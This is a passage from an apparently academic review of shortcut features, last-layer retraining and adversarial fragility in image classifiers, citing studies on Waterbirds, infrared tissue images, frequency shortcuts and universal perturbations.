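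The Waterbirds network without pretraining seems to have lacked the features it needed. Even with a new head, it did little better than chance on its worst group, presumably because 4,795 images are too few to learn what birds look like. Pretraining on ImageNet supplied most of that knowledge. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a head on an ImageNet network that had not been trained on any Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. So the Waterbirds result doesn't show that networks learn useful features in spite of a shortcut. CelebA without pretraining is better evidence for that, because that network had to learn everything from data in which gender and hair colour were correlated.

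They also tested collages of digits and vehicles like those of Shah and colleagues. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network again used only the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head didn't help much, telling cars from trucks about as well as a head on a network trained only on digits (61.4% accuracy). But when 1% of the training collages had a mismatched digit, the network learned the vehicle features too, and a new head could classify the photographs almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone.

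The digit-only network is an important control because a new head can sometimes use features that a network learned for another purpose. In collages with coats and dresses instead of vehicles, a new head on the digit-only network was 92.1% accurate, although that network had never been trained on clothing. High accuracy from a new head therefore shows that the information is available, but doesn't show that the original training put it there.

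*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a simple linear shortcut in this model competes with a more complex feature and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible, which fits the collage result.

### What later work found about the test

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same test on networks trained to do well on their worst group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with this special training and 68.8% with ordinary training. After both networks got new heads, the figures were 90.0% and 91.1%, respectively. The special training had improved how the features were weighted, not the features themselves. Results on their other datasets were similar. But a new head does not guarantee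 good performance, since even their best network reached only 50% in its worst region on satellite images with 62 categories.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining works, since some earlier experiments had found gains even without balanced data. They found that the balance of the retraining data explained most of the gains, and that retraining on data with the same balance as the training set gave no improvement. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis of neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same representation. The results support using retraining as a diagnosis, because they suggest that a new head does better when balanced data make the neglected features worth using, rather than from retraining alone.

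The test assumes that a head can use one feature without the other, which requires the representation to keep them reasonably separate. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that they were largely separate in the last layer of the networks it studied. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found less separation with photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But some of the units that the new head relied on responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion only when there wasn't, which no linear head can fully undo.

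However, the patch may not have been the main problem in this dataset. When Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant lesions, the original network's accuracy on them was 65.0%, almost the same as without patches. If the network had treated patches as strong evidence that a lesion was benign, its accuracy should have dropped. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, so much of the improvement may have come from balancing the classes.

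More recent methods still start from the idea that much of the failure may be in the head. *HSFM* (2026) modifies representations to train a better head. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) acknowledges that any method that freezes the rest of the network is limited by the features the network already has.

### Infrared images of tissue

Researchers created the misleading feature in Waterbirds, but *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose preferred feature was real and medically relevant. The team photographed slices of prostate tissue with an infrared microscope, which measured how strongly each point absorbed light in ten infrared bands. They then stained the same slices with the dyes pathologists normally use and photographed them in ordinary colour. For each type of image, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to detect tumours and tested it on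 patients who were not in the training data. They repeated this with 15 different splits of the patients.

The infrared images contain more chemical information, but networks trained on them were only 76.4% accurate, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on the stained images. The margins of error overlap slightly, but the gap is clearer on a measure that doesn't depend on the decision threshold, at 0.83 against 0.91. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert the infrared images into artificial stained images and trained on those, accuracy rose to 83.2%, which shows that the infrared images already contained the necessary information.

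The infrared networks made little use of the tissue's structure. When the researchers distorted the colour, texture and shape of the images in turn, colour (here, the infrared spectrum) accounted for 79% of the total change in the networks' outputs, and texture for 1%. They then replaced every image with its average spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by less than half a point on the infrared images and by more than 20 points on the stained images.

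The infrared networks did much worse than the networks trained on stained tissue when a tumour filled only a small part of the image. In these images, healthy tissue dilutes the tumour's contribution to the average spectrum, although the tumour's shape and texture are still visible.

Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because the networks could classify most of the training images correctly from the spectrum alone. The infrared networks' first-layer filters were unusually smooth and their layers unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the networks lacked spatial features rather than ignoring ones they had learned. Retraining the head on balanced data would test this more directly.

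The problem did lower held-out accuracy here, but 76% might have seemed acceptable without the stained images for comparison. They showed that 84% was possible on the same slices of tissue.

### Shading instead of texture

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found something similar in several tasks that depend on fine texture, such as identifying types of bowel tissue, fabric or ground surface. They used a standard transformation to separate images into components, from low frequencies (gradual changes across the whole image, such as shading) to high frequencies (fine detail). They then removed one component at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy to find out which components a trained network used.

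In the texture tasks, the lowest few frequencies accounted for most of the networks' accuracy, even though the finer detail was more informative. When the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10%. On bowel tissue, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks used a wider range of frequencies, and removing the lowest ones made little difference.

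Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, lowered accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, while blur, which mainly removes fine detail, had little effect. Training without the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. But Şirin and colleagues removed the low frequencies after adding the fog, which also removed much of the fog, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to networks using more features. Some of the networks trained this way also became more sensitive to blur because they depended on the fine detail it removes.

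A test on natural photographs avoids the problem of artificial fog. Networks were trained on objects in some settings, such as grass or water, and tested in a setting they had not seen. They were 4% to 8% more accurate without the lowest frequencies. The bias extends beyond small networks trained from scratch. CLIP, a large pretrained model, also depended heavily on the lowest frequencies, although DINOv3, another large model, depended on them much less.

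### Why confidence stays high

A classifier does not become less confident when the features it ignores contradict the one it uses, because its confidence depends only on its score. With two classes, the usual formula for confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|s|})$, where $s$ is the score. Suppose a background contributes 5 to the score for "waterbird", and the bird itself is strong evidence for "landbird". If the head gives the bird no weight, the score is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, the same as for a real waterbird on that background. If the bird contributed $-4$, the score would be 1 and the confidence would be 73%.

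Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score real networks gave a whole Waterbirds image was approximately the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. Such a sum has no term for disagreement between the two, so a conflict lowers confidence only to the extent that the head uses both features. Training doesn't correct this, since it adjusts confidence mostly on examples where the features agree.

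The infrared networks were overconfident too, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 points on average, compared with 11 for the stained images. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, report a larger gap for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, its average confidence was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%. Neither comparison shows that the number of features caused the overconfidence, because networks can be overconfident on unfamiliar data for other reasons.

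In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 by masking each test image one pixel at a time. They always masked the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, and stopped when only 5% of the pixels remained, about 50 scattered across a 32-by-32 image. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images, and was slightly more confident about the fragments. People classified only 19% of the fragments correctly.

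Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on fragments alone, which were about as accurate on fragments of new images. They concluded that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that hold throughout the dataset, which would explain why test accuracy doesn't expose them. This argument may be flawed because the procedure chose pixels to preserve the first network's answer, so the positions of those pixels could themselves reveal the class.

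The fragments show that a few pixels are enough for a confident answer, but the network may still use the others. The pooled swan classifier, which adds up colour, background and outline, would still answer "swan" if we kept any one of the three and set the other two to zero, so it would pass the same test even though it uses all three. A different result does suggest some narrowness. When fragments chosen for one ResNet-18 were given to another that differed only in its random starting point, the second network classified just 26% of them correctly. Each network had apparently settled on its own selection of the available patterns.

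### Too few features, or the wrong ones?

A classifier that used only the bird's shape would ignore most of each Waterbirds image and still do well on any background. A failure under shift may therefore come from using an unreliable feature rather than from using few features. The two explanations are hard to separate after a failure, because any feature that misleads a classifier under some shift is by definition unstable under that shift. The amount of harm depends on the other features, which can override the one that failed if the classifier gives them enough weight.

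Waterbirds is mainly evidence about unreliable features. The network that had seen only matching backgrounds was 94% accurate without any background, so it was not short of other features to use. The repaired networks may even have used fewer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new heads with the Lasso's penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. When Le and colleagues repeated the procedure, 65% of the weights in the Waterbirds head became zero. Without the penalty, the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues measured was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. (They had only about 500 images to train 2,048 weights, so the penalty may have helped mostly by preventing overfitting.)

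The infrared study is better evidence that narrowness can be harmful by itself. The average spectrum reflects real differences in the chemistry of tumours and was a useful guide in new patients, but relying on it still lowered accuracy by about seven points. Standard methods for making networks more robust, many of which discourage the use of unreliable features, recovered at most four of those points. Most of this harm, however, is a steady loss of accuracy rather than the sudden failure that a misleading background causes.

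Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from photographs of galaxies and satellite images of land. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 1%, so those frequencies were useful and not a shortcut, but accuracy on corrupted images rose by 3% to 7%. This suggests that depending heavily on a good feature is risky, although removing the frequencies also removed part of the corruption.

To isolate the effect of number, an experiment has to change how many features a classifier uses while keeping their reliability the same. Lin and colleagues come closest. They added 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits, and in training each patch's colour always matched the digit. In the test images, each patch lost its connection to the digit with probability $p$. The patches were therefore all equally unreliable. Two networks with different random starting points learned to use different subsets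 of them, and averaging the networks' outputs produced a classifier that used more patches:

| Probability $p$ that a patch fails | First network | Second network | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Averaging the scores of several networks helps because features that fail separately tend to lead to different wrong answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of a brown dog standing on grass. One network relies partly on the background and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies partly on the fur and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 correctly favour dog. When the researchers used a single coloured patch instead of 32, both networks learned the same feature and averaging helped little, which suggests that the improvement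 came from using more features rather than from averaging itself.

In this experiment, the number of features used had a small effect compared with their reliability. Going from one network to two gained three to seven points, whereas raising $p$ from 0.70 to 0.90 lost about 45. The patches would not have affected a classifier that read only the digit. They were also artificial and failed independently, which features of natural images often don't. Researchers can't easily fix the reliability of every feature in natural images while changing how many a network uses, and none of these studies did so.

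## Why small adversarial changes follow the directions a classifier uses

Fog and mismatched backgrounds change an image in many ways, and most of those changes have little effect on the classifier's score. An attacker who knows the classifier can leave out the changes that have no effect, and the remaining changes can be too small for a person to notice.

### Only the component along the weights matters

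When an input changes by $e$, a linear score changes by $w \cdot e$, so only the component of $e$ along $w$ matters.

Let $v$ be the difference between typical members of the two classes, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $v$ and $w$. Adding $v$ to an input moves it from one class to the other. Adding only the component of $v$ along $w$ changes the score by the same amount, but that component is only $\cos\theta$ times as long as $v$. The classifier then assigns the input the same class as it would a real member of the other class, although the input has not moved in any direction perpendicular to $w$.

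In the ten-feature example, the averages of the two classes are $2\sqrt{18} \approx 8.5$ apart. Classifier C's weights point straight from one average to the other, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and each average is half that distance, 4.24, from the boundary. Classifier A uses only the strong feature, and classifier B uses only the nine weak ones. Both have an angle of 45°, which reduces the distance to the boundary to $4.24 \times 0.71 = 3$. They have the same angle despite using different numbers of features because the angle depends on how much of the difference between the classes a classifier uses.

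When all the features are equally informative, a classifier that uses fewer of them has a smaller margin. If two classes differ by the same amount in each of $d$ features, and a classifier gives equal weight to $k$ of them and ignores the rest, its Euclidean margin is $\cos\theta = \sqrt{k/d}$ times the best possible. With 10,000 features, a classifier that uses 2,500 of them has half the best possible margin, and one that uses a single feature has a hundredth of it.

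A small $\cos\theta$ isn't always a defect. In the earlier furriness example, a furrier animal moved the representation by $(1, 100)$, but the sensible weights were $(1, 0)$ because the second number also varied with the lighting. With these weights, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.01, and an attacker can imitate a furrier animal by changing the first number alone. A head that also used the second number would be harder to attack in this way but would make many more mistakes when the lighting changed.

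### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* that $\cos\theta$ can shrink as the number of input dimensions grows. In their model, each example starts as a list $z$ of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the last entry is the label. The input is $x = Az$, where $A$ is a fixed $d \times d$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The classifier is a linear network of any depth that outputs the correct label as exactly $+1$ or $-1$ for all $2^d$ possible inputs.

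The theorem has two parts, both of which hold with high probability when $d$ is large:

- Any two inputs with different labels are at least $\alpha\sqrt d$ apart, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A classifier that finds the nearest possible input and gives its label therefore tolerates any change of up to half that length.
- A change whose length stays below a constant, however large $d$ is, can flip the network's answer.

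The network's margin can therefore be only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the best possible.

Changing the label alone moves the input by twice the last column of $A$, which has a length of about $\sqrt d$. But the network's output must not depend on the other $d-1$ entries of $z$, so its weights must be perpendicular to the other $d-1$ columns. Only one direction satisfies this. The last column's component in that direction is a Gaussian number, typically around 1, so the angle $\theta$ between the column and that direction has a cosine of around $1/\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, changing the label moves the input by about 200, but only about 2 of that is in the direction the network responds to.

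This resembles the furriness example, because the network has to ignore most of the label's effect to ignore everything else that varies. The nearest-input classifier avoids the problem only because the other entries of $z$ are known to be exactly $+1$ or $-1$. If they could take any value, the input that fools the network could actually belong to the other class, and no classifier could do better. The nearest-input classifier is also hard to run, because with $d = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs to compare, too many to check one by one. The theorem shows that a large gap is possible, but it depends on a very particular kind of redundancy that a linear network can't use.

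Trained networks mostly behaved as the theorem predicts. With $d = 12$, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden units, and 20 of 50 runs reached perfect accuracy. In 18 of those, the weights had roughly the predicted direction. Over these 18 runs, the ratio of the network's margin to the ideal margin averaged 0.36 when computed from the trained weights, compared with a predicted average of 0.33. In one exception with perfect accuracy, the computed ratio was 0.78 rather than the predicted 0.07 because training had found different weights.

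For a nonlinear network, let $g$ be the difference between two classes' scores. On the straight path from an input to the nearest member of the other class, each small step changes $g$ by the step's length times $\|\nabla g\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the path and the gradient. An attacker who follows the gradient changes $g$ by the step's length times the full $\|\nabla g\|$. If the gradients are about equally large on both paths, the attacker's path to the same total change in $g$ is the length of the straight path multiplied by about the average value of $\cos\theta$.

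A longer version of the paper, *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2024), applies this to images. The researchers covered part of a handwritten 7 until a network classified it as a 1, and took half the distance between the two pictures as the change a person would need to see a different digit. For five such digits, the smallest attacks they found were 25% to 82% of that distance. When they paired photographs of English springers with the most similar photographs of Afghan hounds, the attacks were only 6% to 8% of half the distance, and the direct path between the two photographs was almost perpendicular to the gradient.

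The digits are a fair comparison, since the two pictures differ only in the stroke that matters. The dog comparison is unfair because the photographs differ in pose, background and lighting as well as breed, and a good classifier should ignore those other differences. Ignoring them makes $\cos\theta$ small even if the classifier uses every difference between the breeds. The more cautious title of the 2026 version fits this evidence better.

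### Why random noise does much less harm

Random noise has no preferred direction, so nearly all of it is perpendicular to $w$. In $d$ dimensions, a random change of length $L$ typically has a component of only about $L/\sqrt d$ along any given direction. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and the boundary is at a distance of 1. A change of length 1 straight toward the boundary reaches it, but a random change of length 1 moves the input only about 0.01 toward the boundary or away from it. Random noise would need a length of about 100 to move the input as far along $w$.

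Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out what happens in between, when an attacker can choose the best change but only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. Such a subspace captures about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the length of $w$, so the change has to be longer than the distance to the boundary by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

With $m = 100$ in the same example, this factor is 10. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, therefore needs a change only ten times as long as an attacker who can use all of them. The formula is very accurate when $m$ is at least a few hundred, but it gives only the order of magnitude for a single random direction.

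The result extends to curved boundaries if they are flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. Their proof requires the ball's radius to be at least about $5d/m$ times the distance from the input to the boundary, which is 500 times when the subspace has a hundredth of the input's dimensions ($m = d/100$). They couldn't measure this curvature in real networks, so they tested the formula on four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 images for each network. Even at $m = d/100$, the average change needed was within 10% of the prediction.

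In one demonstration, the attacker could only add faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, which limited the attack to about 1/228 of the image's dimensions. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

The $\sqrt d$ factor doesn't depend on how many features a classifier uses. It applies equally to classifiers A and C, because both have a single weight vector. Gao and colleagues make a related point about their own model, where the ideal classifier also tolerates much more random noise than adversarial change. So a network that withstands noise but not an attack doesn't necessarily rely on too little of the evidence. To show that it does, one has to compare its margin with that of another classifier for the same task.

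### Margins in different frequencies

Random subspaces are also a poor way to find out which directions a network uses, since each of them contains a small part of every direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separates the classes and the other 99 contain only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers and measured its margins in several subspaces:

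| Allowed changes | Median margin |
|---|---|
| along the informative direction | 2.5 |
| anywhere in the other 99 dimensions | 12.4 |
| in a random 3-dimensional subspace | 27.9 |
| in a random 3-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction | 102 |

The network's boundary lay across the informative direction, and the network was much less sensitive to changes in other directions. Someone who measured margins only in random subspaces would have found moderately large margins in all of them and missed the informative direction.

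For images, the researchers measured the margin within one small band of frequencies at a time. They used DeepFool, an attack algorithm that repeatedly approximates the nearby boundary as flat and moves the input to it. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, the margins were small in the low frequencies and large in the high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even, which suggests that the network used features from the whole frequency range.

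These margins could reflect the network's architecture rather than its data. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. The swapped images are unrecognisable to people but contain the same information. For digits and ImageNet, the pattern of margins also reversed, making the networks most sensitive to the high frequencies. The reversal wasn't exact, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, so the architecture had some influence. But the data largely determined which directions had small margins.

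The researchers then removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, keeping a quarter of the frequency components. The filtered images look almost the same to a person. A network trained on the original images was about 93% accurate on them but 27.45% accurate on the filtered versions. A network trained only on filtered images was 89.67% accurate. *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks trained this way did equally well on both versions. The filtered-image network had very large margins in the high frequencies because its training images had no detail there, so it had learned no boundary that such detail could cross. Fine-tuning the original network on filtered images for a few epochs had the same effect, with an accuracy of 90.79%.

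The high frequencies added only about three points of accuracy, yet removing them lowered the original network's accuracy by more than 65 points. In the ten-feature example, redundant evidence protected classifier C, which lost its strongest feature and still made only 0.13% errors because the other nine contributed to the score independently. The CIFAR-10 network evidently didn't use the two frequency ranges independently. The filtered images were also unlike anything in its training data, and unfamiliar images can lower accuracy by themselves, as happened with the Waterbirds network trained only on grey backgrounds. So a classifier that uses additional features can still fail when they are removed. For this particular shift, the network that used fewer features was much more robust.

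Networks can switch abruptly from one feature to another. In another artificial dataset, one linear feature separated the classes with a single threshold but left only a very small gap between them. A second feature left a wide gap but alternated between the classes many times. When the linear feature had a size below 0.2, networks used the alternating pattern and nearly ignored the linear feature. At about 0.5, they switched to using only the linear feature, even though the other one would still have allowed a boundary about ten times farther from the data. The theorem by Morwani and colleagues did not cover linear features this small.

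Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think that adversarial training exploits this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were almost entirely in the low frequencies, but the margins grew most in the high frequencies. Slightly moving the training images in some directions had apparently caused the network to stop using features in others. The researchers also produced a local version of the effect by fine-tuning a network on adversarial versions of only 100 training images. The boundary near those images moved much farther away in the directions of the original attacks, while the boundary near other images changed far less.

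### Directions that many images share

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested whether networks are most vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify. For each class, they found points on the decision boundary near many images, averaged the boundary's curvature at those points, and ranked directions in the input space by how strongly the boundary curved along them. Moving an image along the flattest directions hardly changed the network's class scores.

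They then kept only the images' components along a chosen set of directions. In many cases, relatively few strongly curved directions were enough for most of a network's accuracy, while the same number of flat directions was nearly useless. Perturbations from standard attacks lay mostly in the same strongly curved directions. When the researchers confined the DeepFool attack to a subspace useless for classification, it needed much larger changes to fool the network.

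For a linear classifier, this result is inevitable, because the direction that determines the score is also the direction in which the score is easiest to change. The experiments also showed that these networks had few important directions compared with the number of pixels, and that many images shared them. On CIFAR-10, adding a faint diamond pattern made the network classify a deer as a frog, and the same pattern worked on most other images. The curve of frog score against pattern strength had nearly the same shape for every image, so the pattern seems to have contributed to the score almost independently of the rest of the picture.

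It follows that removing the vulnerable directions should also remove useful information. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again before giving them to AlexNet, an early image network. They attacked 2,000 images with perturbations designed for the original network, then made the same perturbations ten times larger:

| Reduced width of the image | Accuracy without an attack | Labels changed by the original perturbation | Labels changed at ten times the size |
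|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no reduction) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the images appears to protect well against small perturbations, with only a modest drawback, but most of that protection disappears when the perturbations are larger. Even at ten times their original size, the perturbations were only about 2% as long as the images. An attacker who knew about the shrinking could succeed without enlarging them, because when the researchers restricted DeepFool to the directions that survived shrinking, it found perturbations as small as before.

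Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing the network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy. That holds for a network that has already learned to use them. The CIFAR-10 network trained on filtered images did without a range of directions and lost only about three points of accuracy, because it could learn to rely on others during training.

*Universal perturbations* are stronger evidence that images share vulnerable directions. A universal perturbation is a single change that alters the classifier's answer for most images. To construct one, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used the following procedure:

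1. Start with a perturbation of zero and go through a set of training images one at a time.
2. If the current perturbation doesn't change an image's label, find the smallest additional change that does, and add it to the perturbation.
3. If the perturbation is now larger than a fixed limit, shrink it to that limit.
4. Repeat until the perturbation changes enough of the labels.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compute, for each network, a single perturbation that could be added to any image. It could change each pixel value by at most 10, where the largest value in an image is typically about 250. On 50,000 new photographs, these perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. For one network, GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images changed more than 30% of the labels, even though at least half of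 ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in that set.

Universal perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were made for. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels assigned by each of five other networks. So different networks trained on the same data seem to rely on some of the same directions. When a universal perturbation was added to the images, GoogLeNet assigned most of them to a few classes, which fits Jetley and colleagues' finding that particular directions correspond to particular classes.

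A network has more than one such direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the procedure with the images in different orders, they got different perturbations, and any two of the five they compared were nearly perpendicular. They then fine-tuned one network on images that contained universal perturbations from a pool of ten. A new universal perturbation still changed 76% of the network's labels, down from 94% before fine-tuning.

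### A boundary that is close in fifty directions

The projection argument suggests that an input should be vulnerable in very few directions. If each of ten classes has a linear score, the only directions that matter are the nine differences between the correct class's weight vector and those of the other classes. A change perpendicular to all nine cannot alter the predicted class, however large the change.

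Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that real networks are vulnerable in many more directions than this. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, then repeatedly for the smallest such change perpendicular to all those already found. They stopped at 50 directions, a limit they reached for every image.

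The table shows a network's accuracy when an attacker moves each image a given distance along the first or the tenth of these directions. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. On unchanged images, accuracy is 95% with ordinary training and 91% with adversarial training.

| Length of the change | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
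|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |

With ordinary training, a change of 0.25 along the tenth direction alters most of the classifier's answers, even though a linear classifier would have at most nine vulnerable directions. Blocking the most vulnerable direction, or even the first nine, would therefore give little protection.

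The researchers also tested random combinations of the directions they had found, and the boundary was usually close along these combinations too. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, and more slowly than the number of dimensions. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or that the boundary reaches the input only in narrow spikes. However, they counted only the combinations that kept every pixel within its valid range, which could be as few as 40% for the ordinary network. Larger changes are more likely to leave that range, so the true distances along these combinations may be somewhat greater.

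On handwritten digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Paiton and colleagues suggest this is because most pixels in these images are already fully black or white, which limits how they can change. The search on CIFAR-10 stopped at 50 directions, so that number is not an estimate of the total.

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. Perturbations became noticeable to a person at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the choice between the two tested architectures did.

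These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Fawzi and colleagues, whose formula works only if the boundary is nearly flat, because they tested random subspaces. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves much more within the subspaces that contain the closest boundary points than within random ones. A boundary can therefore be nearly flat in most directions and still curve strongly in the few dozen that an attacker would choose.

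In the experiment with filtered images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that removing the high frequencies moved the CIFAR-10 test images by an average of 0.025, on the same scale as the distances in the table. Those distances cast doubt on this number. If the nearest boundary is typically about 0.1 away even in the worst direction, a change of 0.025 could hardly lower accuracy from 93% to 27%. The networks were different, which may explain the mismatch, but the 0.025 may also be an average per pixel rather than the length of the whole change.

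### One input or the whole classifier?

Saying that a classifier "uses a few directions" can mean two very different things: that it is sensitive to only a few directions near each input, or that the same few directions determine its answers everywhere.

Very small adversarial changes almost automatically follow the directions a classifier uses. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Near any one input, a network's scores are approximately linear, so the smallest change that alters the answer is proportional to the difference between two classes' gradients. That change therefore lies in the span of all the class scores' gradients, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of about 150,000. The proof applies to any classifier with smooth scores, including one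 that makes perfect use of all the evidence.

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to attacks that take many small steps, since each step also lies in a subspace of this size. But the gradients change as the input moves, so later steps can lie in different subspaces from earlier ones. This presumably explains how the CIFAR-10 networks could have 50 vulnerable directions near each image even though they have only ten classes.

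The second claim is closer to narrow dependence, and universal perturbations partly support it. However, the directions that images share are not the ones in which each image is most vulnerable. The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited by Euclidean length were about 4% as long as a typical image, while the perturbations that Jetley and colleagues computed separately for each image were about 0.24% as long. The comparison is rough because they used different networks, but fooling a network seems to take a much larger change along a shared direction than along one chosen for a particular image.

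On the clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied, the averaged classifier and the network with one unit per cluster are each sensitive to a single direction near any one input, but only the averaged classifier has the same direction everywhere. Counting sensitive directions near a single input would therefore not distinguish the two, even though their margins are very different.

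## When relying on fewer directions makes a classifier more robust

An attacker who can change every feature slightly does the most damage to a classifier that adds up evidence from many weakly predictive features. A classifier can become more robust to this attacker by ignoring most of these features.

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of examples and $-y$ in the rest. Each of the $d$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.03, and a classifier using one weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time.

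Averaging the weak features works much better. The average still has a mean of $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d = 0.01$. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ toward the wrong class, which is only 6% of each weak feature's standard deviation. The weak features then have a mean of $-0.03y$, as if the example belonged to the other class, and the averaging classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, whose magnitude only drops from 1 to 0.94 at most, so a classifier that uses only that sign is still right 95% of the time.

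Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier, however sophisticated, faces this tradeoff. If its error rate on ordinary data is at most $\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

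The proof depends on the 5% of examples where the strong feature is wrong. To be more than 95% accurate, a classifier has to follow the weak features in at least some of these cases. But the attack makes an ordinary example look just like one of these cases from the other class, so the classifier follows the weak features there too and gets the wrong answer.

More training data doesn't help, because even the best possible classifier for ordinary data is fragile in this setting. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$), ordinary training of a linear SVM finds a fragile classifier, whereas adversarial training finds the one that uses the strong feature.

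In one experiment, researchers trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation with the label. Ordinary training on only the most predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier. As the researchers added pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

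The averaging classifier becomes less accurate than the strong feature alone only when the attacker can shift each feature by more than about 0.014. With a shift of 0.01, it would still be right 97.7% of the time.

### Early experiments with low-rank networks

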